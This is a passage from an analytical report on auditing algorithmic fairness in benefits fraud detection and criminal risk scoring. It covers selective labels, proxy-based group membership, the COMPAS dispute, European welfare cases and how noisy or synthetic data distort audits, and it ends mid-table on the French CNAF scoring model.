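The labels are selective because the office checks only the people it flags. It doesn't know the truth about the other 900 people in group A and 840 in group B.

Suppose u of the 900 unflagged people in group A have committed fraud. The model wrongly flagged 70 people, and the other honest claimants number 900 − u, so

$$\text{false positive rate in A} = \frac{70}{970 - u}$$

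If u is zero, the rate is 7.2%. If all 900 are frauds, the only honest people in the group are the 70 the model flagged, and the rate is 100%. The same calculation gives a range of 13.4% to 100% for group B. The gap between the groups could therefore be anything from 87 points in B's favour to 93 points against it.

Nobody believes that all the unflagged claimants are frauds, however, and even a loose limit helps a great deal.

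| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30% | 18.75% |
| False positive rate, no assumption | 7.2% to 100% | 13.4% to 100% |
| False positive rate, if at most 5% of unflagged people are frauds | 7.2% to 7.6% | 13.4% to 14.0% |
| Recall, no assumption | 3.2% to 100% | 3.4% to 100% |
| Recall, if at most 5% of unflagged people are frauds | 40% to 100% | 42% to 100% |

For the two false positive rates to be equal, at least 448 of the 900 unflagged people in group A, about half, would have to be frauds. The office could correctly object that the auditor can't know the false positive rates, but to claim they are equal it would have to argue that this many unflagged people are cheating. Recall remains uncertain even with the 5% limit, because the model could be catching every fraud in one group and well under half in the other.

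An auditor who calculates the false positive rate only among investigated claimants gets 100% in both groups, because the office investigated nobody without a flag. The groups therefore appear to be treated equally. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, and that official assessments under laws such as the EU AI Act may be wrong as a result. The statistical parity difference avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes (*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, 2026).

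A common remedy is to fit a second model to the investigated cases and use it to predict the missing outcomes. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) takes this approach and calls it extrapolation. Liu and colleagues set out two conditions under which such corrections give exact answers. Among people with the same recorded attributes, those investigated must be as likely to have committed fraud as the rest, and every kind of claimant must have some chance of being investigated. An office that investigates everyone above a threshold and nobody below it fails the second condition. This is probably why standard corrections often fail even when the data include all relevant information, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018).

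Differences between officials can help auditors, because one official may examine a case that another would have let pass. If the office assigns claims to investigators more or less at random, the stricter investigators' files show what the lenient ones missed. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses these differences, but concludes that the assumptions needed for an exact answer are too strong and derives bounds for use when they fail.

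The simplest solution is for the office to investigate a random sample of unflagged people. Suppose it has a large caseload with the same proportions, checks 300 unflagged people in group A, and finds seven frauds. With 95% confidence, the share of frauds among the unflagged is then between about 1.1% and 4.7%, which means that recall is between about 41% and 75% and the false positive rate is between about 7.3% and 7.5%. An auditor needs a good reason to demand this, because it requires 300 investigations, nearly all of innocent people.

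Random checks work for fraud because an uninvestigated claimant has either committed fraud or not, and someone could still find out. Bail decisions are harder to check because a defendant held in jail has no chance to reoffend outside it, so there is no fact to discover about what that person would have done.

Liu and colleagues also show that an auditor can sometimes prove that a better rule exists without knowing the missing outcomes. They measure accuracy by the share of wrong predictions and fairness by statistical parity. As an extreme example, if the benefits office flagged nobody, it would make 40 fewer errors in group A and 100 fewer in group B, and the gap in flag rates would vanish. These improvements don't depend on how many frauds the office missed, because it would miss them under either rule. But they do depend on treating a missed fraud and a wrong flag as equally bad, which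 the office would certainly dispute.

### When group membership has to be guessed

Sometimes the office knows every outcome but has no record of who belongs to which group. US lenders, for instance, are not allowed to collect applicants' race for most loans other than mortgages. Auditors often estimate race from surnames and addresses, using census data. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method in a case over car loans against Ally Bank, which settled for $98 million.

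An auditor may have one dataset linking addresses to decisions and another linking addresses to groups, but none linking groups to decisions. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that such data generally can't determine the disparity between groups, however many records there are. Unless the address perfectly predicts either the group or the decision, several disparities fit the data equally well.

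Suppose the benefits office's claimants live in two districts, and the auditor knows the following.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In group A | 800 | 200 |
| In group B | 200 | 800 |
| Flagged | 112 | 148 |

These figures are consistent with the true flag rates of 10% and 16%. They are also consistent with much else. Within each district z, the share of claimants who are both in group B and flagged must satisfy

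$$\max\{0,\; P(B \mid z) + P(\text{flag} \mid z) - 1\} \;\le\; P(B, \text{flag} \mid z) \;\le\; \min\{P(B \mid z),\; P(\text{flag} \mid z)\}$$

Anywhere from none to all of the 112 people flagged in the North could belong to group B, and the same is true of the 148 flagged in the South. The statistical parity difference could therefore be anything from 26 points against group A to 26 points against group B, so the auditor has learned nothing about it.

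An auditor can still calculate a single number for the gap, but relying on it is dangerous because it depends on the auditor's assumptions. Treating everyone in the North as group A and everyone in the South as group B gives a gap of 3.6 points. Weighting each person by the probability of belonging to each group gives 2.2 points. Assuming that each group's flag rate is the same in both districts gives 6 points, which is correct only because the example was built to satisfy that assumption.

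Better proxies narrow the range, though slowly. If each district were 95% one group and the flag rates stayed the same, the gap could still be anywhere from 4.6 points against group A to 15.4 against group B. The auditor could be sure that the model flags group B more often only if each district were more than 97% one group.

Kallus and colleagues tested their bounds on US mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race, so the true disparity was known. With county, income or both as proxies for race, the ranges were wide and contained both the true disparity and zero. The data had no surnames, so this didn't test the surname method. In a second study, of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, genetic variants predicted both ethnic group and dose so well that the ranges were narrow. A benefits office is unlikely to have proxies this good, so its auditor should publish the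 range or find a way to ask claimants their race.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's journalists had the race, COMPAS scores and later arrests of thousands of named defendants, but people still argued for years about their findings. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they assembled the data. A public records request to the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, produced scores for 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records. In a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

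The journalists counted people as reoffending if police arrested them for a new offence within two years, excluding minor matters such as traffic tickets. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the journalists treated everyone who scored above 4 as higher risk.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, reoffended | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, did not reoffend | 805 | 349 |
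| Low risk, reoffended | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Share of reoffenders labelled low risk | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Precision | 63.0% | 59.1% |

COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as White defendants, and it gave low scores to White reoffenders more often than to Black reoffenders.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups, as the precision figures show. Other critics found that the scores were calibrated across their whole range. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, found both claims approximately true and also confirmed ProPublica's error rates.

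All of these figures can be right because 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, against 39% of the White defendants. Chouldechova's formula, given earlier, relates the false positive rate to recall, precision and the share who reoffend. If COMPAS had its overall precision of 61% and recall of 63% for both groups, the false positive rates would still be 41.8% for Black defendants and 25.6% for White defendants. About 16 of the 21 percentage points in ProPublica's gap therefore follow from the difference in reoffending rates alone. Chouldechova also found a large imbalance at a cut-off of 7, which is higher than the ProPublica cut-off that some critics thought too low.

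The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova calculates that if a court added 12 months to the sentence of everyone labelled high risk, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than White defendants who would not. ProPublica's measure seems more important where a score leads to punishment, while Northpointe's matters more to a judge deciding how much weight to give a score.

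Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica also made a mistake with the records. The journalists correctly dropped people scored after 1 April 2014 who had not reoffended, since two years had not yet passed, but kept 998 reoffenders scored after that date. Removing them lowers the two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it counts only people who did not reoffend, and the share of reoffenders labelled low risk barely moves. Precision falls, and if recall stayed the same, it would drop from 61% to about 52% overall. The error therefore made COMPAS look better on the measure its maker preferred.

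ProPublica also made a stronger claim. Using a regression that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than White ones to get a higher score. The evidence for this claim is much weaker than for the error rates, even though the claim seems to describe how COMPAS works.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argued that ProPublica lacked the data to support its claim about race. COMPAS combines a defendant's age with several subscales calculated from a questionnaire. After adding further court records, Rudin and colleagues had all four inputs to the subscale on criminal involvement, but still none of the 12 on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse. If the answers to those questions differ by race, a regression that omits them will attribute their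 effect to race.

Rudin and colleagues also thought ProPublica had handled age wrongly. The COMPAS guide gives a formula in which the score falls linearly with age. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. The decline in the general score slowed with age, from about 0.056 a year up to age 33 to 0.032 up to 50 and 0.021 after that. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so a regression that models age incorrectly can make race look important when it isn't.

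Rudin and colleagues describe ProPublica's regression as linear in age, but the published results show three age bands: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Their objection still applies in a weaker form, because an 18-year-old and a 24-year-old fall in the same band but COMPAS treats them differently.

After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of the score with and without race. Adding race reduced the typical error only slightly, from 0.533 to 0.524 with one method. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account. But their analysis also lacked the same 22 answers, and they admit that nobody outside the company can verify their reconstruction. Their evidence undermines ProPublica's explanation but does not establish another.

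Northpointe's reply supported part of Rudin, Wang and Coker's case. Their *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020) quotes the company's statement that the formula in the guide was "clearly informal" and left out transformations of the variables. They took this as a sign that age probably does enter the score in a non-linear way. Outsiders kept getting basic facts about the model wrong because they had to guess them. Northpointe pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, where Rudin, Wang and Coker had counted charges, and their results became somewhat clearer when they switched. The company, now called equivant, had already objected to outsiders who described the risk score as using 137 inputs. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* explained that most of the 137 items assess defendants' needs and play no part in predicting risk.

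Rudin and colleagues argued that the error rates were invalid too, because they don't control for age or criminal history. They showed that a model using only age would look as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Their conclusion seems to go too far. COMPAS wrongly labelled 805 Black defendants as higher risk, whatever the reason, and auditors can count them without knowing the inputs.

Zaccour and colleagues attribute methodological disputes like this one largely to auditors' lack of access. The full questionnaire data and the formula would probably have settled the argument over the regression. But the argument over error rates and precision would have continued even with full access, because it concerns which kind of equality matters. Rudin and colleagues say they could still identify flaws in ProPublica's analysis, but only because ProPublica had published its data and code.

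### Three benefits cases

The Dutch childcare-benefit investigators had totals by group, not the individual records ProPublica had, but their findings had a direct legal effect. *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, a report by the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), followed complaints from dozens of people that the tax administration's benefits department had discriminated against them because of their foreign origin, according to its summary. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, reports that the institute asked the department for data on everyone who received childcare allowance in 2014 and 2018. The institute wanted to know whether enforcement, including the use of AI to select people for investigation, fell disproportionately on people of foreign descent.

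NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often* (2022) quotes the institute's finding that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for supervision. The Dutch tax publisher Nextens reported that they were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud. The figures probably measure different things, since NL Times adds that the differences were larger for specific forms of enforcement.

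Comparing selection rates can't show whether the model, the officials or some difference between the claims caused the disparity. The institute didn't need to identify the cause, only to decide whether the figures justified a presumption of discrimination. According to Nextens, the tax administration must now prove in each complaint that it did not discriminate, an outcome the government had wanted to avoid. It makes sense to put this burden on the side that holds the model and the case files, and it means that an auditor with only totals can still help shift the burden of proof. In March 2026, the interior minister wrote to parliament about discrimination by public bodies and gave fraud enforcement as one example (Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2026).

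Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, used a model to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. This benefit goes to parents who stay at home with a sick child. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet bypassed the agency by obtaining records through its supervising inspectorate, which had collected them for its own study. In November 2024 they reported that the model disproportionately selected women, people with a foreign background, people on low incomes and people without a degree.

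The Swedish records also covered people whom the agency had checked at random. An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how common incorrect claims are in each group and how often the model flags people whose claims were correct. An auditor cannot estimate either rate from the flagged cases alone. The agency stopped using the model in 2025, while the Swedish data protection authority was examining it.

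The UK's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main benefit for working-age people. The legal charity Public Law Project obtained the department's own fairness analysis, but not the data behind it, through a freedom of information request, and the Guardian reported on it in December 2024. The department had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity" related to people's age, disability, marital status and nationality.

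The department first released the analysis with redactions that hid which groups fared worse and by how much. It said the details would help fraudsters. Without those details, an outsider can't calculate any of the basic fairness figures. In a large caseload, even a trivial gap will be statistically significant, so a gap described only as "statistically significant" could be minor or serious. The department had not tested for differences by race, sex or religion.

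The department nevertheless had no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a member of staff makes the final decision on each claim. An outsider would need to know how often staff clear the people the model flags, and how long those people wait for their money.

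## How reduced, anonymised or synthetic data distort an audit

An office that agrees to share data with an auditor may not share the full, original records. It may send a sample, drop some columns, add random noise to the totals or replace real claimants' records with artificial ones, often for good privacy reasons. Zaccour and colleagues tested how such changes affect an audit by running simulated audits in which they already knew the right answer.

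### The simulated audits

Zaccour and colleagues used two public US datasets. One covers 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015, and the model predicted who would reoffend within three years. The other covers 221,702 people on low incomes in New York State, and the model predicted who had public health coverage. An imaginary agency trained its model on 70% of the records, and the auditor received the other 30%, about 7,750 people for parole and 66,500 for coverage. They repeated this with 100 random splits.

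The auditor measured racial gaps using the statistical parity difference for parole and the average odds difference for coverage. Both models had fairly small gaps, so the researchers created large ones by changing people's recorded race, putting 95% of those with a positive prediction in the disadvantaged group.

The auditor had either confusion matrices for each group, individual records with the model's predictions, or individual records without predictions. In the last case, the auditor knew the model's type and settings, so they trained a replica on 70% of the audit records and tested it on the remaining 30%.

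Zaccour and colleagues then damaged the data in five ways. They reduced the sample under all three kinds of access and added random noise only to the confusion matrices. Where the auditor had individual records, they also removed inputs, deleted values from the disadvantaged group's records, or replaced all the records with synthetic ones.

They checked whether the auditor would still reach the right conclusion, or would report a gap that didn't exist, miss a real one, or name the wrong group as disadvantaged. They also counted how many estimates fell inside the 95% confidence interval from the undamaged data. This test is strict because an estimate can fall outside the interval and still lead to the right conclusion. The table gives the results of the second test for an auditor who has individual records with predictions.

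| What the auditor receives | Parole, small gap | Parole, large gap | Coverage, small gap | Coverage, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the records | 72% | 65% | 70% | 64% |
| 3% of the records | 24% | 18% | 23% | 20% |
| Records without the weakest input | 93% | 12% | 61% | 51% |
| Records without the six weakest inputs | 92% | under 1% | 5% | under 1% |
| 1% of key values missing in one group | 95% | 86% | 61% | 49% |
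| 5% of key values missing in one group | 73% | under 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 20% of key values missing in one group | 4% | under 1% | 24% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records (CTGAN generator) | 3% | under 1% | 6% | under 1% |
| Synthetic records (PrivBayes generator) | 7% | under 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Most real audits are harder than the simulated one. The simulated auditor always knew everyone's race and true outcome, so the study did not test the effects of selective labels or guessed group membership. The models gave yes-or-no predictions, and the auditor compared only two groups. Zaccour and colleagues expect that auditing risk scores or combinations such as race and sex would need more detailed data. They also tested each kind of damage separately, but a real dataset may have several at once.

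### Smaller samples

Estimates from small random samples stay centred on the true gap but vary more. In the parole case, the true statistical parity difference was −0.07, with a negative value meaning that the model disadvantaged Black people. More than 10% of samples of 1,000 people, and 25% of samples of 500, gave a positive value, wrongly indicating that the model disadvantaged White people.

These percentages overstate the risk for an auditor who draws one random sample. With the study's group sizes and prediction rates, sampling error would give the estimate the wrong sign in less than 1% of samples of 1,000 people and about 5% of samples of 500. The published figures are higher because they pool repeated resampling with 100 different splits of the data. They also count any estimate above zero, however small. An auditor who reports a gap only when the confidence interval excludes zero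 would rarely name the wrong group, but would often find no gap.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, shows why such figures need a baseline. Tomar simulated audits that recommend a way of making a model fairer, and hid some or all of the group labels from the methods being compared. The recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. It changed more often, in 53.8% of cases, when Tomar kept all the labels and reran the audit with a different random seed, which also changed some of the sampled data. Tomar always kept the labels for measuring the gaps between groups, so these results offer little reassurance to an office with no record of ethnicity.

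Having more records can help an auditor more than seeing inside the model. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers and simulated auditors who could send each one between 4 and 100 queries. When the auditors estimated the gap in average predictions between two groups, the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access to the model's internal layers. The classifiers had only five inputs, so the result may not hold for larger models.

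### Missing inputs and missing values

Missing inputs affect the gap only if the auditor has to run the model, or a replica, on the incomplete records. If the office calculates the predictions before deleting columns, the gap stays the same. The office can therefore withhold sensitive inputs without affecting this part of the audit, provided it sends the predictions.

Both models had 18 inputs, and Zaccour and colleagues removed them in order, starting with the least important. They judged the parole results unreliable once five to seven inputs were missing, and the coverage results after only two or three. But they also write that removing most inputs doesn't affect the estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the coverage figures. An auditor who has never seen the list of inputs can't tell that one is missing, so may not notice the problem.

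To test the effect of missing values, the researchers deleted entries from the five most important inputs, but only in the disadvantaged group's records, because disadvantaged people tend to have less complete records in real data. With 1% of the values missing, an average of 72% of estimates fell within the baseline interval when auditors had predictions, compared with 25% when they had to train a replica.

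The 25% probably reflects a problem with the replica more than the missing values, because the figure was almost the same (26%) with 5% of values missing. In the large-gap cases, hardly any of the replica's estimates fell within the interval, and with inputs missing they were consistently too low. Zaccour and colleagues attribute this to the smaller test sample, but a smaller sample should scatter estimates on both sides of the true value.

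Retraining also uses up records. For parole, Zaccour and colleagues estimate that the auditor would need data on roughly 20,000 people, about 160% more than the 7,750 in the baseline audit, for 90% of estimates to fall within the interval. Even then, the auditor must know the type of model and its settings, and have real data that closely match the original training data. The researchers warn that a replica audit under worse conditions is likely to mislead.

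### Why poor data usually hide a large gap

When a model's predictions differ widely between two groups, they do so because the groups' inputs differ. Removing some of those inputs makes the groups' data more alike, so the predictions become more alike too.

The benefits model that relies on house moves shows how this happens. As before, it flags 30% of recent movers (20% of group A and 44% of group B) and 5% of everyone else. Suppose a share m of the entries on house moves is missing at random in both groups, and the model treats a blank as "has not moved". The gap the auditor measures is then

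$$0.25 \times (0.44 - 0.20) \times (1 - m) = 0.06 \times (1 - m)$$

With half the entries missing, the 6-point gap shrinks to 3 points. If the column is missing altogether, the gap vanishes.

If entries are missing only in group B, the gap shrinks faster. When a share m of B's entries is missing, the measured flag rate in B is 16 − 11m percent, so the gap is 3.8 percentage points with 20% missing. With 60% missing, the auditor wrongly concludes that the model flags group A slightly more often.

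Missing inputs and values tend to shrink a large disparity, so an auditor who still finds one has probably underestimated it. Zaccour and colleagues therefore think people should take a disparity seriously even when the data behind it are imperfect. Finding no disparity in the same data is much weaker evidence, because the missing data could have hidden one.

The rule has exceptions. When the simulated models had little or no gap between groups, values missing from one group created a gap or exaggerated it. In the benefits example, if 20% of people in both groups had moved recently, the model would flag 10% of each. Blanks in a fifth of group B's entries would lower its rate to 9%, and the auditor would report a gap that doesn't exist. The direction of the error also depends on how the model handles blanks. If it treated them as a sign of a recent move, blanks in group B would widen the gap.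 Small samples can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is. A large gap found in poor data is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one could easily come from flaws in the data.

The large simulated gaps probably exaggerate how quickly bias disappears. The researchers assigned race according to the model's original predictions, so any change to the predictions weakened their link with race. In a real model, race may be related to many inputs, so some of the gap could remain after one is lost.

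### Random noise on totals

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an office publishes. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of possible results S,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon} \, P(M(D') \in S)$$

A smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.5, a published result can be at most 1.65 times as likely with a particular claimant in the data as without that claimant.

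The usual method for a count is the Laplace mechanism. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most one, so the office adds random noise from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with a scale of 1/ε. The noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 2.8 people at ε = 0.5.

The noise is the same size however many people are in the group. If the office publishes a noisy count of flags, noise of 2.8 people shifts the flag rate by 0.3 percentage points in a group of 1,000 and by 5.7 points in a group of 50. The 6-point gap in the benefits example would be easy to see in groups of 1,000, but noise could hide it in a group of 50. Small groups, such as disabled people of one nationality, often have the most to lose from publication and get the least reliable figures.

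When the auditor adds true and false positives from a noisy confusion matrix to get the number of flags, the standard deviation of the noise rises to 4 people. Publishing more breakdowns under the same overall privacy guarantee also increases the noise. If the office publishes separate tables by sex, age and nationality and wants ε = 0.5 for all of them together, each table gets a third of that, and the noise on every count triples to about 8.5 people.

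Noisy totals worked well in the simulations. With the full audit samples and ε = 0.5, every estimate fell within the baseline interval. At ε = 0.05, where the noise on each count is about 28 people, between 63% and 99% of estimates fell within it, depending on the dataset and the size of the gap. Zaccour and colleagues put the lowest usable ε at about 0.5 for samples of 1,000 records.

Zaccour and colleagues recommend that offices publish noisy confusion matrices by default, along with the sample size and the privacy parameter ε. This seems sensible, since it takes the office little effort and lets outsiders check the basic figures. But Zaccour and colleagues don't accept the matrices as a substitute for records, because totals can't show why a gap exists and the office decides which groups outsiders can compare.

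Adding noise to individual records makes an auditor's estimates much less precise than adding it to counts. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the office randomly changes entries with a known probability and the auditor corrects for it. For a yes-or-no column at ε = 1, the office keeps the true entry 73% of the time and reverses it otherwise. If the true flag rate is 10%, the altered records show about 31%. The auditor can correct for this, but in a group of 1,000 the standard error is about 3.2 points. Laplace noise on the count at the same ε adds only about 0.14 points.

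### Synthetic records

Synthetic data look like individual records, so they seem to give the auditor the flexibility that totals lack. A generator learns patterns in the real data and produces artificial records that follow them. Zaccour and colleagues tested four generators (Gaussian Copula, CTGAN, CopulaGAN and PrivBayes) and produced 100 synthetic samples with each.

Whenever the real data contained a gap, the synthetic data understated it. In the large-gap cases, almost no estimate from any generator fell within the baseline interval. PrivBayes showed near-equality whether the real gap was small or large, while the other three generators showed a larger gap when the real one was larger. The apparent exception is the recall gap in the small-gap parole case, where 84% of PrivBayes estimates fell within the interval, probably because the true gap was close to the near-zero gap that PrivBayes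 always produces.

Raising ε for PrivBayes from 1 to 5 made almost no difference, so privacy noise doesn't seem to be the main cause. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation. PrivBayes and similar generators keep only some of the relationships between columns. If a generator drops the link between race and the columns that affect a prediction, it produces artificial people whose race has little to do with the model's predictions for them. Generators also have fewer records of minorities to learn from, and may keep relationships that fit the majority.

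Andrey and colleagues tested synthetic data generators on nearly 490,000 US census survey records, with about ten White people for every Black person. They compared tables of every pair of columns in the real and synthetic data, and measured what share of people would have to change cells for the tables to match. For PrivBayes at ε = 1, this error averaged about 6% for White people and 15% to 16% for Black people. Even with weaker privacy protection, at ε = 100, it was still about 14% for Black people. Training a separate generator for each group worked better. At ε = 10, it cut the error for Black people from 13–14% to about 7%.

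An auditor who uses synthetic data can miss a fairness gap almost entirely. In *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (Yuan and Wang, 2025), one model had a statistical parity difference between men and women of 0.193 on the real income data but 0.011 on the synthetic data. Yuan and Wang still conclude that synthetic data generally preserve fairness measures with reasonable accuracy, because the average error was below 0.1 for every dataset and model. That is a poor test, since many of the real gaps were also below 0.1.

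Their results also show that synthetic data can exaggerate bias as well as hide it. In data on COMPAS defendants, the gap in false positive rates between men and women grew from 0.025 to 0.080, and the gap in recall grew from 0.018 to 0.083. Developers of generators may not notice either problem. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (2026) found that only two of seven representative works on generating tabular data evaluated fairness.

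Synthetic data can work if the office specifies which statistics the generator must preserve. In the version Garcia Bourrée and colleagues tested, the office adds the model's predictions to the real records and makes the generator preserve the joint counts of group, ground truth and prediction. At ε = 10, this gave much smaller errors than querying the model with invented people whose attributes the auditor picked uniformly at random.

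That was an easy comparison to win, and ε = 10 is a weak guarantee, since it allows a result to be up to about 22,000 times as likely with a person's record as without it. More importantly, the joint counts of group, true outcome and prediction are the confusion matrices for each group. An office willing to preserve those counts in synthetic data could publish them with added noise instead, and the auditor would get the same fairness figures without a generator. The synthetic records would help only with questions the office hadn't planned for, and the generator wouldn't have been set up to preserve the statistics those questions need.

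Auditors might also generate synthetic records because no single dataset has everything they need. In *Beyond Internal Data*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) split the columns of real datasets into two parts, one with the model's inputs and the other with race, sex and age, keeping one column in common. They generated complete records from the two parts. Fairness measures calculated on these records were mostly close to the real ones, and nearly all were closer than those from CTGAN, a generator trained on the complete data. For race in the COMPAS data, the best version of their method matched the real average odds difference to three decimal places.

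Their simplest method assumes that, among people with the same value in the shared column, group membership is unrelated to everything else. This assumption happened to hold well enough on their data, but it can fail badly. In the earlier two-district example, it reduced a true 6-point gap to 2.2 points. Kallus and colleagues proved that such data generally can't determine the true gap. Ramineni and colleagues suggest calculating the range of gaps that fit both datasets, which would be safer than relying on one synthetic version.

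There may be a better case for synthetic data when a group has very few real records. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) compared how well synthetic and real test images measure a disease classifier's performance for different groups. For groups with fewer than 1,500 real image slices, the average error was 0.081 with synthetic images and 0.183 with real ones. For larger groups, real images were better, with an average error of 0.070 against 0.178 for synthetic ones. It is unclear whether this would carry over to benefit records, where the generators that Zaccour and colleagues tested lost the differences an auditor is looking for.

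## Auditing when neither the model nor its outputs are available

If an office refuses queries, records and totals, the auditor has no decisions to count and has to test something other than the deployed model. Outside investigators have rebuilt models from published methods, used a formula they obtained to score invented people, tried to test a similar product from the same vendor, and pieced together how systems work from documents and testimony.

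Most of this work can show only that a system with a particular design would harm people. To show that the deployed system does harm them, auditors need some evidence of how it affected at least one person.

### Rebuilding a predictive policing model

PredPol, a US company, sold police forces software that predicted which small squares of a city were likely to have crime that day. Its developers published the method in an academic journal, which is unusual for a vendor. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran that method on police records from Oakland, California.

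The method estimates the rate of crime in square n at time t as

$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta \omega e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

where μₙ is the square's background rate and the sum covers every crime already recorded there. Each recorded crime raises the expected rate for a while. θ sets the size of the effect and ω sets how fast it fades. Police go to the squares with the highest rates. The formula contains nothing about residents' race or income.

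Lum and Isaac chose drug offences because they could estimate drug use without police data, by combining a national health survey with a model of Oakland's population. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city, but police had recorded most offences in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods. The rebuilt model directed officers back to those neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal in both groups.

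They also simulated police recording 20% more crime in the places they patrolled because of the model's predictions, and the predictions for those places rose further. Suppose two squares have the same amount of drug use, but police have recorded 40 offences in one and 10 in the other. If police patrol the first square because of the model's prediction and record 20% more offences, its count rises to 48. Recorded crime there is now nearly five times that in the second square, up from four times, even though drug use hasn't changed in either.

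To build such a replica, an auditor needs a description detailed enough to program, the vendor's settings and the data customers would feed in. Lum and Isaac's result is good evidence that this method would concentrate policing unfairly if a force gave it drug records like Oakland's. But Oakland's police weren't using PredPol, and the company has said it doesn't predict drug offences, because officers' choices affect where they find such offences. Victims report most burglaries, so a burglary model might have quite different biases. The study is most useful as a warning to any force considering using drug records this way.

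### Why a replica needs some real outputs

Suppose the benefits office discloses only that its model takes account of recent house moves and flags 13% of claimants. The auditor knows from a housing survey that 20% of group A and 44% of group B moved recently. The groups are the same size, so 32% of all claimants are recent movers. If a replica flags a share r of movers and a share s of everyone else, it must satisfy

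$$0.32\,r + 0.68\,s = 0.13, \qquad \text{gap between groups} = 0.24\,(r - s)$$

The real model flags 30% of movers and 5% of others, which gives the 6-point gap. A replica that gives moves almost no weight flags about 13% of both and shows no gap. A replica that flags 40.6% of movers and nobody else shows a gap of 9.75 points. All three models fit everything the office has disclosed. The auditor can't find out which replica is closest to the real model by improving the program, because the missing fact is how the real model treats real people. Even the replicas that Zaccour and colleagues trained on real records, with the right type of model, were often wrong.

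A few known decisions help, mostly by ruling replicas out. If a claimant's real flag differs from the replica's, either the replica or the auditor's information about that person is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence. If the replica matches the real decisions for 20 claimants chosen at random, it could still disagree with the model on up to 14% of the caseload, at 95% confidence. Even a replica that never flagged anyone would disagree on only 13%, because that is the share of the caseload the model flags.

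Claimants who contact an auditor are not a random sample either. Most come forward because the office investigated them. A replica that flags all of them may also flag thousands of people whom the office does not investigate, and the auditor would not know. Finding people who were not investigated would help, though they have less reason to volunteer.

### The French family benefits score

CNAF, France's national family allowance fund, gives each household a monthly risk score between 0 and 1, and local offices use the scores to choose whom to check. The model predicts large overpayments, whether or not anyone intended fraud. In 2024, only 7% of the checks prompted by the score found fraud.

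The auditors who published in 2023 had obtained the formulas of retired versions of the model, so their audits were closer to the real model than readers might expect of a "replica". La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* includes the code of two versions, which the group got after the French commission on access to documents ruled on its request. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* explains that Le Monde made its own request in June 2023 and received more.

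| Version in use | What La Quadrature had | What Le Monde had |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 to 2014 | Code, with six variables hidden | Code with all variables named |
| 2014 to late 2019 | Code, with three variables hidden | Code with all 33 variables named |
| Late 2019 to the end of 2025 | Nothing | Code with all but ten variable names hidden |
| From January 2026 | Published code and coefficients | Published code and coefficients |

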